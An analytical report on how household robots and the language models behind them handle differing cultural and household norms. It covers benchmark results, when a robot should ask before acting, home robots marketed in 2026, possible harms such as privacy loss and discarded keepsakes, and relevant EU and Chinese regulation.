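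On SafeWorld, a set of questions about local customs, the share of answers that contained the expected norm rose from 52.4% to 76.8% with the trained norm-writing model. An untrained version reached 72.7%, or 74.1% with three examples in its prompt. When two people graded a sample without knowing which system had written each answer, the version with three examples did slightly better than the trained one (75% against 73%), but the difference could easily be chance. Most of the gain seems to come from having a model write down the relevant norms before it answers, not from the extra training.

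That is encouraging for robots, because a resident could read the list of norms and strike out the wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues recommend letting users contest a norm. But in NormAct, adding general norms from a database hardly changed what the agent did, so the list would have to contain norms that apply to the scene.

Both projects risk passing biases from one model to another. Most of the original material came from datasets made by people, but in CRISP a language model also turned quiz questions and their correct answers into norms. Models then wrote the situations, filtered them and graded the answers. If these models make societies look too similar, as the models in the 90-society study did, the training situations may do the same, and a grader with the same bias would approve answers that reflect it. Zhang and colleagues warn that shared cultural assumptions can remain after their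 checks, because a single family of models both wrote and reviewed the situations. They also point out that advice can match a reference norm without suiting a particular person.

The CRISP and NORMCRAFT datasets are not fully independent. CRISP includes 725 norms from a collection called NormAd, and NORMCRAFT's norms come from a dataset based partly on NormAd.

Kim and colleagues tried broader training, using about 500,000 examples of robots acting and talking in social situations. It raised a small Qwen model's score on the Seollal episodes from 35% to 54%. A better-written prompt alone raised the same model's score to 47%, largely because it included a reminder to speak aloud. Across all of LUDIUS, most of the gain from training came from the model carrying out its decisions more reliably, and its judgement in the safety episodes got slightly worse.

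The main advantage of training is that it requires no effort from the resident. But it teaches the model about countries, and even perfect knowledge of countries wouldn't explain most of the differences between households.

### When should the robot ask?

A robot can find out about those differences by asking, but every question interrupts someone. As with the jar by the sink, it has to weigh the interruption against a possible mistake, and it should ask when

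(1 − *p*) × cost of a wrong guess > cost of the question

where *p* is the probability that its guess is right. The invented example below compares putting a bowl on a shelf, which anyone can undo, with putting a wool jumper through a hot wash, which nobody can. The robot is 90% sure in both cases.

| | Bowl on a shelf | Jumper in a hot wash |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wrong guess | 2 | 50 |
| Average cost of guessing | 0.2 | 5 |
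| Cost of asking | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Better choice | Guess | Ask |
| Ask if less sure than | 75% | 99% |

The LUDIUS episodes about ambiguous instructions apply a similar principle. If someone asks for "that box" and there are two, the robot may ask which one, or it may bring one and swap it if the person objects. It may guess only once. It must ask before it throws something away, changes a device's settings or touches anything private. The six leading models passed about 88% of these episodes, among their best results for any skill.

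The formula treats each decision as if it happened once, but a household robot repeats most of its chores. Suppose it is 80% sure about the bowl. A single guess carries an average penalty of 0.4, compared with 0.5 for asking. If the robot puts the bowl away every day for a month and nobody corrects it, the average penalty for guessing grows to 30 × 0.4, or 12, while the penalty for asking once is still 0.5. If someone corrects it after the first mistake, guessing is still better. The robot should therefore ask more often in a home where people are too polite to correct it.

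How a robot should ask questions also depends on the household. In the CARESSES scenario for a Japanese woman, Mrs Yamada, the robot avoids direct questions. It mentions that a video call with her family is possible, if she likes, and watches her face for a reaction. If it asked her directly, she might say yes out of politeness, and the robot would learn very little about what she wanted.

A more serious problem is that the robot may not realise there is something to ask. In LUDIUS the instruction itself is usually ambiguous, as with the two boxes. But "Tidy the hall" gives no hint that the robot should ask about the dish with the candle stub. If the robot is almost certain, wrongly, that the stub is rubbish, it will throw it away without asking, as it would the withered flowers.

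The robot could get round this by stating its assumptions before it acts on them. TidyBot's summary and NORMCRAFT's list are written in plain sentences, and a resident who would never think to mention the shrine might object at once to "throw away used candles and old flowers". None of these studies tested whether residents would notice such mistakes, or how many sentences they would read before losing attention.

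The robot also has to ask the right person. If Elena tells it to put all the shoes in the cupboard, asking her to confirm will only make it more confident in a rule that harms Ruth. LUDIUS includes such conflicts. In one, a resident wants the air conditioning on in the living room, but another resident, who has a cold, has asked for it to stay off there. The robot should suggest cooling a different room. All the frontier models scored lowest on the episodes about several people's competing wishes, and the best of them, GPT-6 Astra, passed only 77% of those episodes.

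## What happens when the same robot is sold to different households and countries?

A company that sells one robot to thousands of homes can't learn each family's rules in advance. Liu Shaoshan, who directs an embodied-AI centre in Shenzhen, says in *居家机器人，何时进家门？* (人民日报海外版, 2026) that nobody can train a separate system for every household, so robots will have to adapt quickly to new tasks. Until a robot adapts to a home, it relies on its defaults, which will suit some buyers better than others. Most of the consequences are still predictions, because few housework robots had reached paying customers by late 2026.

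### Home robots in late 2026

In the United States, 1X is taking orders for NEO, a humanoid meant to fold laundry, organise shelves and tidy rooms. It costs $20,000 to buy (The Robot Report) or around $500 a month to rent (OODA Loop, *1x neo household robot set to launch by the end of 2026*). The company's Californian factory can build 10,000 in its first year (The Next Web, *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots*). 1X planned to deliver the first ones to private customers by the end of the year (heise online, *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*), but it is unclear whether any customer has received one.

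In China, more homes seem to have robots, but the robots do less housework. In *WAIC观察｜机器人进家*, 胡 (2026) quotes a co-founder of the Shanghai company 未来不远, who says more than 500 families pay to use its robot. It mainly keeps children company and watches over older people who live alone, though it can also put away toys and clothes. Staff from two other makers at the same exhibition said their robots did chores only as demonstrations and that they had no plans yet to enter homes. Some companies are focusing on companionship instead. China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026) reports 13,361 advance orders for UBTech's lifelike U1 series, and China Daily's *Robotics companies eye homes as potential market* (2026) describes the Qiyuan Q1, which is 88 cm tall and fits in a backpack.

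| Robot | Place | Stage | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEO | United States | Orders open, first deliveries planned for 2026 | $20,000, or about $500 a month |
| 未来不远's robot | China | Over 500 paying homes, according to the company | 3,000 yuan (about $440) a month |
| UBTech U1 | China | Deliveries due to start in September | From 119,800 yuan (about $17,600) |
| SeeLight S1 | Wuhan | At work in one housing complex, according to the company | Free trial |
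| Figure 03 | San Francisco Bay Area | Company test in 30 homes | Figure rented the homes |

The SeeLight S1 comes from Hubei Giga World Robot, a company in Wuhan. China Daily's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026) reported on June 8 that the company would place 100 robots in ordinary households, starting in the third quarter. A day earlier, Shen and Du's *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (2026) had reported that the first 100 were already being tested in households, though the demonstration it described took place in a model apartment. A promotional article from late August, 今日热点网's *媒体聚焦丨红星美凯龙携手拾光 SeeLight，让通用机器人离“家”更近一步* (2026), says the S1 had begun working in real homes in a Wuhan housing complex, but doesn't give the number of households. The company had probably put some robots into homes by then, but these accounts don't establish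 that 100 families received one.

The company planned to choose families with different structures, which would have helped it study homes like Elena and Ruth's. But a trial in one city would show little about how well the robot fits other countries.

People still do some of these robots' work from a distance. Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) describes NEO as controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset, while The Robot Report says owners can book an operator for chores NEO doesn't yet know. 1X has not specified which functions will be fully autonomous, so nobody outside the company can say how much operators will do. During a session, the operator's idea of a tidy shelf affects the result, so a family may face a person's cultural assumptions as well as a model's.

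The models differ between robots too. According to iFixit, NEO uses Redwood, a model 1X designed for the robot's body, and a separate language model for talking to people. eWeek's *1X’s $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026* describes NEO's AI as a mix of OpenAI's models and 1X's own. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, expect general-purpose models to take a growing part in decisions such as where objects belong. They report that Figure, a Californian maker of humanoids, has connected its robots to OpenAI's models for this purpose. A robot could therefore learn to move from one company's data and use another company's model to decide where the bowls go.

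According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, Figure's latest model for controlling movement, Helix 2.5, started from random settings and was trained on Index, a collection of recorded human behaviour. Its predecessor started from a model trained on web images and text. Helix 2.5's priors about homes would then come mainly from the people who record themselves, whose homes are also an uneven sample of the world's.

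### What people have observed in homes

Figure ran the largest of these tests with published success rates. The company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area that its robots had never entered and had the robots tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. The robots completed the whole task in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026). A version without the Index training completed it in 9%. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, still sees a substantial gap between such demonstrations and dependable housework.

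Figure's tests are good evidence that a robot can cope with unfamiliar furniture, but Figure used the same definition of success in every home. The robot had to put 13 to 15 toys in a basket. When it made a bed, it had to pull the pillows and the corners of the quilt up to the top third of the bed and leave them flat. In a home where people roll up their bedding every morning and put it in a cupboard, a robot that met this standard would have done the job wrong.

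The more detailed news accounts of home robots from 2026 mention slow movements, missed commands, high prices and worries about privacy. Those by 胡, 人民日报海外版 and China Daily describe no case of a robot breaking a family's customs. This is weak evidence that such failures are rare, because few robots are in homes and one that mostly puts away toys has little chance to break a custom.

Makers seem to choose chores with local buyers in mind. In its promotional video, the S1 cooks stir-fried tomatoes and eggs, hangs washing out to dry and cleans its hands with wet wipes after cleaning the toilet. 1X's website shows NEO vacuuming, folding laundry and unloading a dishwasher. The difference may be mostly in the advertising, since the S1 can also load a dishwasher. China Mobile's robot dog adapts to its owner rather than to a country. If the owner asks for things "the way I usually have them", a language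 model sets the rice cooker and other appliances to the owner's usual settings.

Other Chinese makers plan to gain experience outside ordinary homes first. 芝诺机器人, whose robots make beds in pairs, is starting with hotels, laundries and care facilities. The S1's makers have agreed to work with a chain of furniture malls, which they expect will help their models understand real homes. These are sensible places for a robot to learn to spread a quilt, but it could also learn a poor relevance prior there. A hotel has one standard for every room, and most of what guests leave behind is rubbish. A showroom contains no keepsakes. A robot that carried these expectations into a home would be too ready to clear things away.

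### From a poor fit to a harm

A robot gives worse service in a home that its prior doesn't fit. It searches more rooms, recognises fewer objects and gives up on more chores, so two families could pay the same rent for the robot and get different amounts of housework. Researchers have measured early parts of this problem, such as image models' lower accuracy on objects from poorer homes, but no one has compared how much housework a robot completes for families in different cultures.

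Families can teach the robot when its assumptions don't fit their household, but some will have to teach it much more than others. In this invented example, 50 household norms come up in the first month, and the robot attempts 150 chores.

| | Home the prior fits | Home it doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Norms guessed correctly | 45 (90%) | 30 (60%) |
| Norms someone has to correct | 5 | 20 |
| Chores that need a remote operator | 15 (10%) | 45 (30%) |

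The robot's accuracy is only a third lower in the second home, but the family has to make four times as many corrections. If every correction worked, the robot would eventually perform equally well in both homes, and a satisfaction survey after a year might show no difference. The survey would not measure the extra work, which would fall mostly on whoever was at home with the robot. Language models' answers also match surveyed preferences better in some countries than in others, though the size of the gap depends on the scoring method.

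**Exposure of private matters.** A home that confuses the robot needs more help from operators (last row of the table), so strangers look into it more often. The people the robot serves worst would then also lose the most privacy, and they may not have agreed to it. The S1's makers say they will collect data only with users' informed consent, but the grandmother or a guest is unlikely to be the person who signs.

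Some protections work without any knowledge of culture. In 人民日报海外版, Liu advises processing images on the robot where possible, collecting only what the task needs, and protecting the data with measures such as encryption. 1X promises zones in the home that NEO will never enter and the ability to blur people's faces. A zone could keep an operator out of a bedroom if the family remembers to set one, but blurring faces would not hide other private details, such as a box of antidepressants beside the bed.

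A robot will destroy something a family values only if its model misclassifies the object as rubbish, with enough confidence that the robot doesn't ask, the robot has access to a bin, and nobody notices before the rubbish is collected. The risk is greatest for families whose valued objects the model classifies as worthless, and a better cultural prior would reduce it. A maker could also prevent the loss at a later step by having the robot leave every bag of rubbish for a person to check and take out. This would be less convenient for every household, including those whose belongings the robot classifies correctly.

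People may find it easier to change their own habits than to keep correcting a machine. Owners of robot vacuum cleaners already lift cables and chairs off the floor before a run. If a tidying robot kept moving a family's shoes from the hall mat to the cupboard, the family might complain a few times and then start putting them there themselves. The robot's records would then show shoes in the cupboard, as its prior predicted. If the company trained its next model on those records, that prior would become even stronger.

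No one has tested this sequence with household robots. The closest evidence comes from a writing experiment. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) asked 118 people in India and the United States to write short texts about subjects such as a favourite food and a festival. Only some participants saw AI suggestions as they typed. The model tended to suggest pizza and Christmas. Indian participants accepted a larger share of suggestions than Americans did (25% against 19%), but they edited them more often and their writing sped up less. The suggestions made Indian participants' writing more like the Americans'.

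The experiment therefore found versions of two of the predicted harms, extra correcting and a drift towards the model's default. The two can occur together, since people who edited many suggestions still ended up writing more like Americans.

The analogy fails in several ways. A writer can ignore a suggestion by typing on, but a robot may already have moved the shoes, and having to move them back could put more pressure on residents than on writers. On the other hand, a suggestion arrives while the writer is still deciding what to say. A family has usually settled where its shoes go long before it buys a robot, and other people in the house will notice a change. Participants in a short writing task also had little reason to resist the suggested wording, while a habit may matter to a family's religion or health. Ruth, for example, can't start using the cupboard to suit the robot. The experiment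 also measured short-term changes in texts, not whether habits lasted after the suggestions stopped.

### Why the harm might be smaller

Local makers could remove part of the mismatch. A company in Wuhan is likely to test its robot in Chinese flats, with Chinese speech and the appliances people there own. If Chinese, Indian and Brazilian companies each built robots for their own markets, no single default would spread everywhere. A non-American language model might also help, but the evidence is mixed. DeepSeek favoured American brands less than other models did, yet it did no better than the American models in Ng and Kasneci's audit. Local makers also export, and a robot that suits Wuhan might not suit Lisbon. Even in Wuhan, it would have to serve families who disagree with each other.

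Buyers can also return a robot that doesn't suit them. EU law generally gives people 14 days to withdraw from an online purchase, and renting makes it easier to leave later. Euronews' *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (2026) describes a company that charges €26 an hour, so a dissatisfied customer could stop booking. The risk of losing customers should push makers to fix visible faults such as broken plates. That incentive is weaker when the harm takes months to appear or falls on a relative who didn't choose the robot.

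Returns can also hide the problem from the company. Suppose the company sells the robot to 1,000 homes where it works well and 200 where it doesn't, and 10% of the first group and 60% of the second return it. That leaves 900 homes in the first group and 80 in the second. The second group has shrunk from 17% of customers to 8%, so average satisfaction rises even though the robot hasn't improved. To find out why, the company would have to ask the families who returned the robot and look at different kinds of household separately.

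Human cleaners and carers bring cultural assumptions too. A cleaner may throw away offerings or put pans in the wrong cupboard, and most families manage by explaining what they want. Without a robot, some people would have no help at all. One couple who wrote to the Wuhan company, both 75, struggled to cook and clean without help. For them, a robot that put the bowls in the wrong cupboard could still be a great improvement.

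Robots running the same model tend to make the same mistakes, unlike human cleaners, whose mistakes vary. Suppose 10,000 homes each have a shrine with withered flowers. If one in ten cleaners would throw the flowers away, about 1,000 families would lose their offerings. If the homes instead use robots that share a model, and there is a one in ten chance that the model treats the flowers as rubbish, the expected loss is the same, but either no families or all 10,000 could be affected. The company could then correct every robot with one update, provided that someone reported the mistake and the company recognised the objection as more than one family's preference.

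### Rules on home robots

None of the Chinese or European rules described below explicitly requires a maker to test a household robot across cultures. In July 2026, two Chinese industry bodies, the China Humanoid Robotics Committee of 100 and the China Machinery Industry Federation, issued an initiative on humanoids for emotional companionship. It urges companies to practise "technology for good" but is not a law. UBTech says its robots are for emotional companionship and are "not boyfriends, girlfriends or partners". This statement limits how people may use the robots but doesn't specify whose manners the robots should follow.

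China's binding 2023 interim measures on generative AI require providers to take steps against discrimination on grounds that include ethnicity, belief, country and region. The measures cover services that generate content such as text, images and sound for the public in mainland China, so they may apply more clearly to a robot's speech than to physical actions such as choosing where to put a family's shoes.

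The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, comes closest to a cultural requirement. Article 10 requires developers to train and test high-risk systems on data that takes account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use them, as far as the system's purpose makes this necessary. A maker of a high-risk robot sold in both Portugal and Finland might have to show that its data suited homes in both countries.

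Many of a household robot's decisions would probably fall outside this duty. For machinery, the Act's high-risk category mainly covers AI that performs a safety function in products that need an outside assessment. Software that stops an arm before it hits a child could qualify, but software that decides whether a candle stub is rubbish probably would not. The Act also lists emotion recognition as high-risk. UBTech advertises that the U1 recognises more than 20 emotions, so a European version might need suitable data for reading faces but not for clearing shelves. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems.

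European product law deals mainly with physical safety. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 20, 2027, also requires makers to consider the psychological stress of working near a machine. Where relevant, machines that learn and act with some autonomy must respond to people "adequately and appropriately", in words and gestures. The regulation doesn't define "appropriately" as including local manners, though a regulator could read it that way. The General Product Safety Regulation, which fills gaps left by more specific laws, requires makers to consider risks to children, older people and people with disabilities, as well as differences between the sexes, but it does not mention culture.

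The EU's new product liability rules apply to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. They treat software as a product and cover injury, damaged property and lost data. They would help a family whose robot dropped a television, but a family whose robot threw away an offering of flowers would first have to show that the robot was unsafe, not just untrained in their customs. Even then, the flowers would have almost no value as property, and any payment for distress would depend on national law.
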